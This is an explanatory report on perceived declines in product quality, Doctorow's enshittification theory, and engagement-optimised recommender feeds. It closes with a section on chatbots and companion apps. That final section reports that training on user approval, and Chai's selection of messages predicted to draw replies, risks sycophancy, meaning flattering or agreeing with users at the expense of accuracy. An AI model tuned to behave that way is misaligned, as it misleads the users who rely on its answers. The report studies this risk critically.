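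People also tend to attribute what they dislike to AI. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, analysed an online test in which 11,123 people judged whether each of 50 pictures was made by a human or an AI. The median participant got 60% right. Participants were 22.1 percentage points more likely to judge a picture human-made if it was their favourite, after allowing for differences between people and between pictures. This held for both AI and human pictures. Participants named their favourite after guessing, so believing that a person had made a picture may have led them to prefer it. But the same pattern appeared in an experiment with poems, where readers rated the poems before guessing. If people attribute work they like to humans, they will blame AI for some bad work that humans made.

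In a Danish survey described in *AI-driven imitation can increase semantic diversity in news while omitting source information* (2025), 1,201 people tried to identify an AI-written news snippet, and most often chose the one a human had written. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) reports a similar problem in 863 critical reviews of Amazon bestsellers, where some reviewers used "AI-generated" as a general insult for shallow or formulaic writing. Others had good evidence, such as chatbot replies left in the text or an author who did not seem to exist. Suspicion of AI appeared in 35.1% of critical reviews of books about generative AI and in no more than 6% for any other category. The subject may have made readers more suspicious, or more of those books may have been AI-written.

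People's general opinions of AI can also affect these judgements. For *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked American adults about six supposed effects of AI text, including more falsehoods and blander writing. Among those who took a side, people with an unfavourable view of AI agreed with these claims 91.3% of the time, compared with 71.1% for everyone else. Dislike of AI may make people notice its faults, but it may also result from noticing them.

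Dolezal and colleagues report that 75% of respondents said they were running into more false information as AI text spread, but the published shares for that question add up to 110%, so the true figure may be lower. When the researchers checked samples of web pages from August 2022 to May 2025, months with more AI text did not have significantly more factual errors. They did find that pages became more alike in meaning and more cheerful. However, the test used only 33 monthly averages and had no comparison group, so it could easily miss a modest rise in errors, and anything else that changed steadily over those years could explain the increases in similarity and cheerfulness.

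Finally, people can mistake rising expectations for falling quality. A customer who used to wait ten minutes for an answer and now waits five may be less satisfied because they have come to expect one in a minute. Standards can shift without people noticing. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues showed people a long series of dots and asked whether each was blue. As blue dots became rarer, participants began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. Similarly, as serious failures become rarer, customers may start to count smaller ones as serious.

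Complaints about AI itself may involve the same shift. Jackson (2026), in *Why AI feels worse (even as it gets better)*, describes asking Google's Gemini which replacement bulb a car's indicator needed. Gemini repeatedly answered that the light had no bulb, even after Jackson sent a photo of it, and corrected this only when Jackson took the bulb out and sent another photo. In 2021 no consumer chatbot could have processed the photo. Jackson thinks AI feels worse because companies are rationing their best models and charging more for them, which would be a real loss of value. Where an older version of a model is still available, researchers can test whether the product or the standard has changed by giving both versions the same questions and having people rate the answers without knowing which version wrote them.

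## Enshittification: why a company might degrade its own product

A company that makes its product worse would normally expect to lose customers. Cory Doctorow's theory of enshittification is meant to explain why some companies can do it and make more money. He set it out in a Berlin lecture in January 2024, which he published on his blog, Pluralistic, as *My McLuhan lecture on enshittification* (2024).

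### Three stages and four constraints

Doctorow's main example is Facebook. In the first stage, after opening to the general public in 2006, Facebook spent its investors' money on pleasing users, who got a feed of posts from people they had chosen to follow. People joined because their friends were there, and each new member gave others a reason to join. Economists call this a network effect. The network effect also made leaving hard, because anyone who left alone would lose touch with friends, and 200 friends could hardly agree on when to leave and where to go.

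In the second stage, Facebook used this audience to attract business customers. It sold advertisers cheap, closely targeted ads and put news publishers' links in the feeds of people who had not asked for them. In the third stage, once advertisers and publishers depended on it too, Facebook raised ad prices and did less to stop ad fraud. Publishers had to post more and more of each article on Facebook itself to reach even their own followers, and users saw few posts from friends. Doctorow says that platforms die after this stage.

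Doctorow thinks executives always wanted to degrade their products, but four constraints used to make it unprofitable. *Enshittification; AI common sense; academia's crisis* (Bernoff, 2025) lists them as they appear in Doctorow's 2025 book: competition, regulation, interoperability and the power of tech workers.

Doctorow argues that competition weakened when governments let large companies buy their rivals, and that regulation weakened because a handful of giants can agree on what to tell lawmakers and afford to keep lobbying them. Workers who objected to a harmful change could once threaten to leave for a better job, but mass layoffs, such as Google's 12,000 job cuts in 2023, made that threat less convincing.

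Interoperability is the ability of one product to work with another, with or without permission from the other product's maker. Doctorow illustrates it with ad blockers, using invented figures. A manager proposes making a website's ads 20% more intrusive to earn 2% more per user. If this drives 20% of users to install an ad blocker, the site stops earning anything from them, and revenue falls to 0.80 × 1.02 = 81.6% of what it was. The risk is lower in a phone app, where blocking ads usually means breaking the app's encryption. Doctorow says American copyright law makes that a crime, so the company keeps its extra 2%.

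### What does not count as enshittification

Many products get worse or more expensive for other reasons. A company that cuts costs may pass the savings on to customers, and a price rise may only reflect higher costs. A cereal maker that cuts a box from 500 grams to 450 is relying on shoppers not to notice, but they can buy another brand next week. Sometimes a company makes a mistake. In May 2024 the speaker maker Sonos released a redesigned app that lacked features its customers relied on. Its sales suffered, and its chief executive left the following January.

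One way to tell these cases apart is to ask whether the company would make the same change if customers could easily leave. *Breaking Free* (2026), a report by the publicly funded Norwegian Consumer Council, describes how Snapchat announced a fee in October 2025 for storing large collections of "memories", the photos and videos that users had saved in the app over many years. Snapchat would have found it harder to charge if users could have moved everything to another app with one click.

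The Norwegian Consumer Council's examples of enshittification also include streaming services that added advertising to paid subscriptions. These examples are less clear because most viewers can cancel within minutes, so the companies may only be raising their prices in another form.

### The argument and its premises

Doctorow's theory can be written as an argument with three premises:

1. Users cannot easily leave.
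2. Making the product worse earns the company money.
3. Nothing outside the company stops it.
4. Therefore, the company makes the product worse.

Users do sometimes leave. In August 2010 the link-sharing site Digg introduced a redesign that made publishers more prominent, much as in Doctorow's second stage. Many users moved to its rival Reddit, and two years later Digg's owners sold it off in parts. In 2023 the maker of Unity, software for building video games, announced a fee that would have applied even to games already years in development. At the Global Game Jam, where people build small games in a short time, the share of games made with Unity fell from 61% in 2023 to 36% in 2024. The company eventually dropped the fee.

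But people at a game jam start from scratch, so they can switch software easily. A studio halfway through a large game would have had to rebuild much of it. Large networks also seem to be harder to leave than Digg was. The economist Paul Belleflamme, in *“Enshittification”, Explained*, points out that dominant platforms rarely collapse from being too greedy. Most carry on, worse but still profitable.

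The best-known evidence for the second premise concerns Google. According to the Norwegian Consumer Council, which cites an American court ruling, a 2020 Google study showed that the company could make its search engine worse without much effect on search revenue. This is good evidence that users would stay, but it doesn't show that worse results would have earned Google more, or that Google went on to make them worse.

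The Council goes further, claiming that Google deliberately makes searches harder to complete so that people see more ads, and that its search has got steadily worse since 2020. It bases the claim about Google's motives on a Gizmodo article and an essay by the critic Edward Zitron. The claim of steady decline is hard to reconcile with the study by Bevendorff and colleagues, which found that affiliate spam in Google's results fell slightly in 2022–23.

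The evidence on Amazon is more direct. In his original essay on Pluralistic, Doctorow searched the site for "cat beds" and found that the whole first screen was ads. The technology publisher Tim O'Reilly reports in *Rising Tide Rents and Robber Baron Rents* (2024) that 16 of the first 20 products in a typical Amazon search were ads. He and colleagues at University College London found that the most-clicked sponsored products cost 17% more and ranked 33% lower by Amazon's own measures of price, quality and popularity. In late 2023, Amazon's advertising revenue was growing by 27% a year and its online sales by 9%.

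These figures suggest that worse search results can be profitable, though nobody outside Amazon knows how much more it would have sold with better ones. The figures also cover a short period. Belleflamme argues that a platform cannot take value from its users and sellers indefinitely, because they create much of it. If enough of them leave, there is less value in total, even though the company takes a larger share of it.

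Regulators sometimes stop companies, which counts against the third premise. After a European Commission investigation, Apple had to let other companies' payment apps use the iPhone's contactless chip. But penalties are often small. In April 2025 the Commission fined Meta €200 million for making users of Facebook and Instagram choose between paying and accepting targeted advertising. Meta took in that much about every ten hours in the third quarter of 2025, based on the revenue figure the Norwegian Consumer Council gives.

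Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion follows only if the company puts profit first and correctly judges how much users will tolerate. Unity's managers misjudged this, and some owners would rather protect a good reputation than earn more this year.

Products can also decline when the premises are false. Belleflamme gives the example of food delivery in China, where Meituan, Ele.me and JD.com competed fiercely and spent billions on discounts. Customers were delighted at first, but the companies squeezed restaurants and cut riders' pay, and in such a contest worse conditions for riders soon lead to worse service for customers. Too much competition caused this decline, so more competition would not have helped.

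### Spence on quality

The economist Michael Spence analysed a related problem in 1975. He showed that a monopolist can choose the wrong level of quality because it considers the customers closest to leaving, while the benefit to customers as a group depends on the average customer.

Suppose 100 people pay $20 a month for an app that costs almost nothing to run. The app is worth $24 to 70 of them and exactly $20 to the other 30. Better support would cost $2 per user. It would be worth $4 to each of the 70 and $1 to each of the 30, or $3.10 on average, so it is worth providing. But if everyone pays the same price, the company can raise it by only $1 before the 30 leave, which doesn't cover the cost. If it let them leave and charged the rest $28, it would make 70 × ($28 − $2) = $1,820 a month, less than the $2,000 it makes now, so it doesn't improve the support.

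The company can also err in the other direction. If the 30 cared more about support than everyone else did, it might provide better support than the average user would pay for.

On a free service, ads take the place of the price. Belleflamme notes that market power then tends to result in lower quality, since there is no price to raise. Spence's reasoning implies that people who would never leave Facebook have little influence on how many ads it shows, however much they dislike them.

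### Switching costs and Krugman's "general theory"

A company whose customers will find it hard to leave has a reason to attract them with a bargain and make the money back later. Economists call this "bargains then rip-offs". Customers do not necessarily end up worse off overall. If a bank pays a customer $200 to open an account and then collects $150 in excessive fees, the customer is still $50 ahead. Belleflamme therefore looks at the whole relationship, and sees exploitation as a serious risk when customers gain little from the early bargain and lose a lot later. People who join late may bear the later losses without having received the bargain.

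In *The General Theory of Enshittification*, Paul Krugman applies similar reasoning to any business with network effects, though he says the title is a joke and he has no general theory. In his small mathematical model, a firm sets its price as its customer base grows. A low price brings in customers, and each makes the product more attractive to others, so the early discount is an investment. Once the base is large enough, the firm does better by charging its existing customers more, and the price suddenly jumps.

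The firm in Krugman's model then raises its price enough to stop growing but not enough to drive customers away, so it stagnates instead of dying. He thinks this describes Facebook so far, since its user base has levelled off but not crashed. His model has no variable for quality, and he assumes that worse service and extra ads would work like higher prices. That is plausible, but Spence's result shows that price and quality are not fully interchangeable when some users care about quality more than others.

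O'Reilly's account of the timing fits Krugman's model. The share of American adults using the internet reached 82% by the end of 2012 and was 83% in both 2013 and 2014. With fewer new users to attract, companies whose share prices depended on rapid growth turned to making more money from existing users. In an interview with the Rockefeller Foundation, O'Reilly uses the term "algorithmic attention rents" for what platforms earn by using their algorithms and designs to keep people on a site longer than they need to be.

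Recommender systems contribute to this because a company can easily and almost invisibly change a ranking formula to shift value from users to advertisers. The change was well under way years before ChatGPT, so generative AI is not part of the explanation.

### How far a company can go

Suppose a product is worth 10 to its user, the best rival is worth 7, and the time and trouble of switching amount to a loss of 2. Switching would leave the user with 7 − 2 = 5, so they will stay as long as the product is worth at least 5. The company can therefore degrade it by up to 5 without losing the user. In general, the limit is the product's value, minus the rival's value, plus the loss from switching.

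| | Rival's value | Switching cost | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 7 | 2 | 5 |
| An AI agent moves the user's data | 7 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| The rival gets worse | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Both | 5 | 0.5 | 5.5 |

An AI agent, an assistant that can carry out tasks by itself, might copy a user's files, contacts and settings to the rival. If that cuts the switching cost to 0.5, the company can degrade its product by only 3.5. But AI could also make the rival worse, for instance if slop fills every video app or every broadband company replaces its support staff with a poor chatbot. If the rival falls to 5 while the switching cost stays at 2, the limit rises to 7. If both changes happen, the limit is 5.5, so the company can degrade its product slightly more than at the start, even though switching has become much easier.

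AI can affect the other numbers too. A new AI search tool worth 9 would lower the limit from 5 to 3. An assistant with two years of notes on its user's work might raise the switching cost to 4 and the limit to 7.

Most companies will degrade their products less than the limit allows. Some changes annoy users without earning the company anything, and because users differ, some will leave before the limit is reached.

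Network effects raise the limit a lot. Suppose a rival social network is worth 7 to a user whose friends also switch, but 3 to a user who switches alone. The limit is then 10 − 3 + 2 = 9. An agent that copies the user's photos and contacts lowers it only to 7.5, because the user's friends are still on the old network.

Companies can also block agents from their services. According to Pluralistic, when Facebook was small it offered new members a bot that logged in to their Myspace accounts, copied their messages to Facebook and sent their replies back. Doctorow says that anyone who built a similar tool for leaving Facebook today would face legal threats. The Norwegian Consumer Council reports that Meta has also restricted other companies' AI services on WhatsApp, and that the European Commission has opened an antitrust investigation into the restrictions.

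### The Norwegian report and its remedies

*Breaking Free*, published in February 2026, covers far more than social media. After the Norwegian smart-home company Futurehome went bankrupt, its new owners began charging about €100 a year for heating and lighting controls that had been free. Samsung added advertising to smart fridges that had sold for $1,899 to $3,499. HP blocks its printers from using cheaper ink from other companies, and some carmakers charge a monthly fee for heated seats already built into the car.

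These are strong examples of lock-in, because people rarely throw away an expensive device over one bad update. Most of them don't follow Doctorow's three stages, though, because a fridge maker, for example, has no sellers or publishers to attract and then exploit. The Norwegian Consumer Council acknowledges that makers of connected devices differ in this way, and most often degrade them purely for their own profit.

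Generative AI takes up nine of the report's 77 pages before the notes, and about a fifth of its footnotes. The chapter covers support chatbots, slop, AI search summaries and AI features that users cannot easily turn off. Its clearest before-and-after case is the payments company Klarna, which claimed that AI had replaced 700 support agents and then changed course after satisfaction fell. The rest of the chapter is mainly individual incidents and predictions. The report makes a good case that companies can exploit lock-in, but offers much less evidence that AI has made products worse.

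The Council wants governments to make it easier for users to leave. Portability would let them take their photos, playlists and contact lists with them. Interoperability would let them stay in touch with people who stay behind, as a Gmail user can write to someone on Outlook. In the social network example, portability lowers the switching cost, and interoperability raises the rival's value to someone who leaves alone. If that value rose from 3 back to 7, the limit would fall from 9 to 5.

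Under the EU's Digital Markets Act, Meta has begun connecting WhatsApp to two outside messaging services. The Norwegian Consumer Council wants the same rule for social networks, along with a right for outside developers to offer add-ons that block ads or replace a platform's recommender. It also recommends stricter merger control, penalties large enough to deter, and breaking up some companies.

Other proposals would help alternatives grow, such as having public bodies favour open-source software, which anyone may use and modify. The German state of Schleswig-Holstein expects to save €15 million a year on Microsoft licences by switching, for a one-off cost of €9 million. The Norwegian Consumer Council's *Digital products and services are getting worse* (2026) reports that the Council and 58 organisations and experts put some of these demands to the Norwegian government, and that sister organisations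 sent similar letters in 12 countries.

Opening up platforms has risks. Facebook once let outside apps collect information about users' friends, and one such app gave the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica data on up to 87 million people. But companies also use security as an excuse for restrictions. In its antitrust case against Apple, the US Department of Justice called the company's privacy and security arguments an "elastic shield". A regulator that requires interoperability has to decide which restrictions really protect users.

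### Whether AI companies will do the same

O'Reilly expects AI companies to degrade their products. He starts from economic rent, which is income above what a company could earn in a competitive market. New technology companies earn "rising tide" rents because they create something valuable that also benefits many others. Once growth slows, they use their power to keep profits at the level investors have come to expect. He calls these "robber baron" rents. In April 2024 he put AI companies in the first phase, but he saw no reason why they should be immune to the incentives that had changed Google and Amazon, since they also have investors who reward growth and executives paid in shares.

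Others think the change may come sooner. An opinion piece in the Belgian newspaper De Standaard compares today's free and cheap chatbots to Facebook's early years. OpenAI lost $5 billion in 2024, when paying users brought in $3 billion, and forecast total losses of $44 billion by 2029. Doctorow told the journalist Steven Levy, in remarks quoted by the blogger Scott, that the industry's "terrible economics" mean companies cannot afford to wait. He added that users cannot see inside an AI model, so companies could easily hide a decline. OpenAI's decision to put advertising in ChatGPT fits this prediction, but ads do not by themselves make the answers worse.

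Early losses are weak evidence that a company plans to exploit users later. Many new companies lose money while they grow, and an AI company could become profitable without making its product worse if the cost of running its models fell fast enough.

Competition is a better reason for doubt. A chatbot is useful even to someone whose friends don't use it, and someone who dislikes ChatGPT can try Claude or Gemini the same day. If a user values ChatGPT at 10, the best rival at 9.5 and avoiding a switch at 0.5, OpenAI can degrade ChatGPT by only 1 before the user is better off leaving. In ProMarket's *The Digital Economy*, Ketan Ahuja argues that AI coding agents give customers enormous value for very low fees. But he warns that the number of competitors is shrinking, and he wanted the courts to block SpaceX's purchase of the coding tool Cursor, which has since gone through.

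Google's record suggests that the competition is real but may favour companies that are already dominant. According to Battelle Media, more than a billion people began using Google's AI Mode chatbot almost overnight after the company built it into its search engine, which gave ChatGPT a very large rival. Few start-ups could have reached so many people so quickly, however good their product.

Switching may also become harder as assistants store more about their users. If the switching cost in the ChatGPT example rose from 0.5 to 3, the limit would rise from 1 to 3.5, even with an equally good rival. Rock, in *Are LLMs the Best That They Will Ever Be?*, warns that unless companies disclose more about how they run their AI products, the products may get worse even as the technology improves. O'Reilly wants AI companies to publish the figures they use to manage their businesses, and to start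 now, while they still have reason to treat users well, so that outsiders can later see when that changed.

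## Engagement optimisation in recommended feeds

Engagement optimisation means tuning a product to raise measured use, such as clicks, time spent or return visits. Most large social feeds work this way. Doctorow's theory is about companies that put revenue ahead of their users, but a feed can also serve people badly when the company is trying to please them, because the company infers their preferences mainly from their behaviour.

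### How a feed is ranked

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes the system behind one of China's largest short-video apps, with more than 400 million daily users. The app shows the average user about 400 videos a day, of which they watch about 120 for at least five seconds. Each time the phone requests more videos, the system narrows billions of them down to several million candidates and predicts how the user will respond to each. The predictions use features of the video, circumstances such as the time of day, and an "embedding", a long list of numbers that summarises the user's tastes. The system then multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results for each video. It sends the 10 to 20 videos with the highest scores and learns from how the user responds to them.

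The company determines which videos the feed favours when it sets the weights. Suppose a second of viewing counts for 1 point, a like for 100 and a share for 500. If video A has a predicted viewing time of 30 seconds, a 2% chance of a like and a 0.2% chance of a share, it scores 30 + 2 + 1 = 33. Video B, with a predicted 20 seconds of viewing, a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a share, scores 20 + 10 + 5 = 35 and ranks first. If the company stops counting shares, A ranks first, with 32 points to B's 30.

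Twitter's formula in April 2023 combined predictions of ten kinds of engagement, such as replying, retweeting or staying on a tweet for at least two minutes (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*). Platforms also run surveys and offer "not interested" buttons, but most users rarely respond to either, so nearly all the data comes from their behaviour.

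Learning from behaviour also makes some errors hard to correct. If the system wrongly predicts that someone dislikes cookery videos, it will seldom show them any, so it will get little evidence that the prediction was wrong.

### When more engagement leaves users worse off

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare a platform to a party host in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*. A guest eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips, so the host concludes that the guest loves them and refills the bowl. The guest may have been hoping that somebody would take it away. Refilling the bowl would have been right if it had held salad.

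Their mathematical model gives each user an impulsive self and a reflective self, and treats the reflective self's preferences as the user's real ones. The user looks at one item after another. When an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user moves on to the next without thinking. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to leave. Four numbers determine what happens:

- *v* is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it is still interested.
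- *W* is the value of whatever else the user could have done in that time.
- *q*, the "span", is the chance after each item that the reflective self still wants more.
- *p*, the "moreishness", is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self.

The reflective self stays interested for 1/(1 − *q*) items on average and gains *v* − *W* from each. After that it gets nothing from the feed, but the user keeps scrolling for as long as the impulsive self is hooked. This adds an average of *p*/(1 − *p*) items, each of which wastes time worth *W*. For a whole visit, therefore:

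items seen = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

net benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

If the net benefit would be negative, the reflective self doesn't open the app at all. With *v* = 3, *W* = 1 and *q* = 0.8, making the feed more moreish has these effects:

| Moreishness (*p*) | Items per visit | Net benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
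| 0.909 (10/11) | 15 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0 (user stays away) | 0 |

As moreishness (*p*) rises from 0 to 0.8, the user sees 9 items instead of 5 and benefits 40% less. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the company can change only moreishness, the level that maximises engagement always leaves the user with no benefit. Any further increase makes the user quit, which would baffle a company that had seen earlier increases lengthen visits.

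Longer visits can also be a good sign. Suppose the company leaves moreishness at 0 and finds content with a span of 8/9 instead of 0.8. Visits again lengthen from 5 items to 9, but this time the user's benefit rises from 10 to 18. The company's data on visit length are the same in both cases.

More generally, if the feed that maximises engagement differs from the one that is best for the user, it must either be more moreish or hold people's interest for longer with less valuable items. For example, a long series of how-to videos could hold someone's interest when one short video would have been enough, even if that person never acts on impulse.

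Maximising engagement nearly maximises user benefit when none of the available content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. If moreishness never exceeds 0.05 and every kind of content has an average value within 0.1 of 3, a user who could have had a benefit of 10 from five items loses at most about 1.2 when the company maximises engagement. Some moreishness can be good for users if moreish content is also more enjoyable. If the average value in the example rose steadily from 3 to 4 as *p* went from 0 to 1, the user would benefit most from a *p* of about 0.55.

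In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the company wants only to make its users happy. It has no advertisers to please and doesn't rely on switching costs, so the problem differs from enshittification and needs different remedies. More competition would not help if every rival interpreted its data the same way. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that even an altruistic outsider offering a browser add-on that re-ranked the feed according to clicks would make the same mistake. A company that tunes a chatbot on users' approval could also make it.

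A company can ask people how they feel about the time they have just spent on its feed. If satisfaction drops after the longest visits, the feed is probably keeping people scrolling for longer than they would like. A company that learns this and changes nothing because the extra scrolling sells ads is no longer making an honest mistake. Its behaviour is much closer to the enshittification Doctorow describes.

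The model assumes that a user's reflective self correctly foresees how much time a visit will waste, so a user can get less from the app than they might have but never ends up worse off for having it. This assumption favours platforms, since real people may misjudge the waste or stay on an app because their friends do. But the reflective self isn't always the better judge. Someone who says they want documentaries may have a good evening watching cat videos.

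### What users say about the ranking

Milli and colleagues tested whether Twitter's ranking gave people what they said they wanted. They published their hypotheses and planned analysis in advance, then recruited 806 American users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the ranking algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers also gathered the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants rated these tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see others like them.

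Overall, users rated the algorithm's choices slightly higher than tweets in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations (a measure of how much ratings vary). But they rated its political tweets 0.18 lower than the chronological feed's. The algorithm's tweets were also angrier, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostile to the other political side, by 0.24. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with this ranking than with a chronological feed, so more use did not mean that people preferred the political tweets they were shown.

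These results don't support the stronger claim that engagement ranking gives people feeds they dislike. Overall, readers slightly preferred the posts it chose, which made them a little happier as well as angrier. The algorithm also influenced the chronological list, since people often follow accounts that it has shown them.

Ranking by what users say they want also has drawbacks. When Milli and colleagues used each person's ratings to pick the best ten of their roughly 20 tweets, the resulting feed was less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it dropped tweets from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. With so few tweets to choose from, the exercise is weak evidence of what a platform could do with millions.

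Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, studied how people explain the difference between what they value and what they click on. They surveyed and interviewed 20 Americans aged 18 to 24, all of whom said they wanted high-quality news but engaged with posts from less reliable sources in a mock feed. Participants mostly blamed the algorithm for favouring engagement over quality. When asked to put together a feed for an imaginary person, they chose more reliable sources and found the result more satisfying than a feed built to maximise engagement.

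The researchers deliberately excluded four people who showed no gap, so the study can't show how common the gap is. The task also let participants choose for somebody else, and people may choose what seems good for another person even if they wouldn't enjoy it every day themselves.

### A sleep reminder that increased late-night use

In spring 2022, the Chinese video app asked 28 celebrities to record short videos telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. It randomly assigned a tenth of its users to a group that was more likely to see these videos. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the system added a bonus to the videos' scores until one had appeared in the user's feed. Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others.

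During the campaign week, the bonus group used the app 14.75% more at night and 2.18% more overall. Only about 18% of this group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the other group, so the effect on people who saw one because of the bonus must have been much larger. Luo and colleagues estimate a 93% increase in their night use. Overall use stayed about 1% higher for six weeks after the campaign, and night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week.

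The celebrity reminders are unlikely to explain all of these effects by themselves. Luo and colleagues think the recommender had been showing some users too little celebrity entertainment, detected their interest when they responded well to the reminders, and kept acting on it after the bonus ended. In support of this, they found that feeds shifted towards categories popular with fans of celebrity videos. The extra night use may also explain some of the shift, if people watch different things at night.

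Luo and colleagues interpret the change as a better match between users and videos. Under Kleinberg's model, the system may instead have found videos these users couldn't stop watching. The main outcomes all measured use, so the trial can't show which explanation is right, or whether anyone was more tired the next day. It does show that a company can try to reduce use and fail if the recommender keeps learning from whatever people watch.

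### Trials of alternative rankings

Until recently, researchers needed the platform's help to test a different ranking. They can now use a browser extension that reorders the feed before the user sees it, often with a language model to classify the posts. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) used this method on X (formerly Twitter) with 1,256 people for ten days.

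The largest such trial covered Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 American election. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 9,386 people to the platforms' normal rankings or to one of five alternatives. Two alternatives ranked posts higher if they showed qualities such as curiosity and compassion, and one of these also ranked insults and outrage lower. The other three added reliable news or replaced political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes or would interest both Republicans and Democrats.

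On average, the alternative rankings reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. They had no detectable effect on well-being. Participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations, mainly because of the rankings that added news or challenged stereotypes. The ranking that moved insults and outrage down reduced hostility without significantly worsening people's experiences.

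Time spent fell by 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 on Reddit, but rose by 19 seconds on X. If X's own ranking had already maximised time spent, any change should have reduced it. In an interview for Stafford's *Another algorithm is possible*, Stray said of the pattern, "No, we don't know why". Stafford speculates that X had made its feed so infuriating that the alternatives came as a relief. The extension worked only on computers, and most people use social media on their phones, so changing the feed on phones too might have larger effects.

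The trial shows that a platform can make its feed less divisive without a large drop in use. It doesn't show what would happen if a platform ranked posts by how glad people were to have seen them, because the rankings it tested were meant to improve politics rather than users' enjoyment.

A trial on the social network Bluesky came closer to measuring enjoyment. Researchers gave 2,000 Democrats and Republicans one of three feeds for eight weeks around the same election (Northwestern University, 2026). One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, and another was chronological. According to Kellogg Insight's *Can we take the doom out of scrolling*, the third was a new design that gave less prominence to accounts that engagement ranking usually amplifies too much, without favouring any political view.

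Both alternatives showed people less contentious material than the engagement feed did and gave them a positive experience. According to a summary of the paper *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, people with the engagement feed enjoyed Bluesky less after the election, while those with the new design enjoyed it at least as much as before, even though they rated individual posts as slightly less enjoyable. Bluesky's users may not be typical, but this is some evidence that a feed can make a platform less enjoyable even when people enjoy its individual posts slightly more.

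### Whether users would choose a better algorithm

The Norwegian Consumer Council wants to let outside developers replace a platform's recommender. That would help only if people could tell a good recommender from a bad one. *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms* (Schleef, 2026) tested whether they can, in an online experiment that used lotteries in place of products. Each lottery paid $0, $5 or $10, with different odds. One algorithm ranked the lotteries only by how well they suited the participant's attitude to risk. The other also favoured lotteries that would cost an imaginary platform less.

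The 284 participants spent ten rounds with each algorithm, without being told how the algorithms differed. They chose lotteries worth about 70 cents less on average with the platform's algorithm. They then got $1, which they could keep or spend on raising their chances of getting a particular algorithm for the last ten rounds. On average, they spent 14 cents in favour of the better one.

In a February 2026 version of the paper, Schleef reported that when the better algorithm was worth $1 more to someone, they offered only 15 cents more for it. Schleef concluded that people underestimated its value. The July revision excludes 12 people with extreme answers and lowers that figure to about 8 cents, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

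The better algorithm was overpriced, so neither figure shows that people undervalued it. Spending the whole dollar raised the chance of getting it from 50% to 100%, and only one of the last ten rounds could count towards the payment. Someone who gained 70 cents a round from the better algorithm could therefore expect only 35 cents back for their dollar. As the July version acknowledges, people earned the most by spending nothing, whatever their attitude to risk.

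In the February version, 88 of the 298 people paid to get the platform's algorithm, which is a more worrying sign for the Norwegian proposal. If many people can't identify the better of two algorithms after ten rounds with each, they may also struggle to choose among rival recommenders for a social feed, where the differences are harder to see. But they would have much longer to learn and could read reviews.

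### The case for ranking

A chronological feed can bury a close friend's news under 50 posts from a busy football club. Ranking is meant to prevent this, and people use platforms less without it. Luo and colleagues say that earlier trials that either switched people to a chronological feed or deactivated their Facebook accounts reduced use and engagement by roughly 20% to 50%.

A drop of that size shows that ranking matters to users, but people would also use a feed less if it were less tempting. According to Kleinberg and colleagues, people who gave up social media for an experiment did not seem less happy, and some seemed happier. The ratings in the Twitter audit are better evidence that ranking helps, because participants gave them on reflection, but those ratings suggest that it helps only a little.

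The evidence from online shops is stronger. *How do recommendations help consumer search products* (2023), a field experiment in online retail, found that shoppers were more likely to buy when they saw recommendations, mainly because the recommendations helped them find products of better value to them. The benefit was greatest where prices and tastes varied most. Schleef cites a similar trial at the furniture retailer Wayfair, in which shoppers shown personalised rankings searched more actively and bought more often.

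Buying a sofa takes more thought than letting the next video play, so a purchase is a better sign of what someone wants. But Schleef also cites work by the economist Aaron Kaye, who found that when recommendations match shoppers more closely with products, sellers can charge them more, and the higher prices cancel out shoppers' gain.

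## Engagement optimisation in chatbots and companion apps

Developers can tune a chatbot to whatever users respond to, even though it has no list of posts to rank. This risks sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or good advice.

### How user approval enters training

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates ChatGPT. After a language model has learned from text and examples of good answers, engineers train it further with reinforcement learning. The model answers practice prompts, software scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several "reward signals", such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. To estimate whether users like an answer, a company can use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from the app.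 Users never see the practice answers, so developers commonly train a second model to predict how users would rate them.

User approval matters again before release, when OpenAI gives the new version to a small group of users and looks at their ratings, their choices between side-by-side answers, and how they use it.

Some makers of companion apps, which offer conversation with an AI friend, partner or fictional character, have trained models specifically to increase engagement. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the companion app Chai did this. Chai used past conversations to train a model that predicts whether a user will reply to a given message. The chatbot then drafted several messages at each turn, and the app sent the one predicted to be most likely to get a reply. Conversations became up to 70%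 longer, and retention of new users rose by more than 30%.

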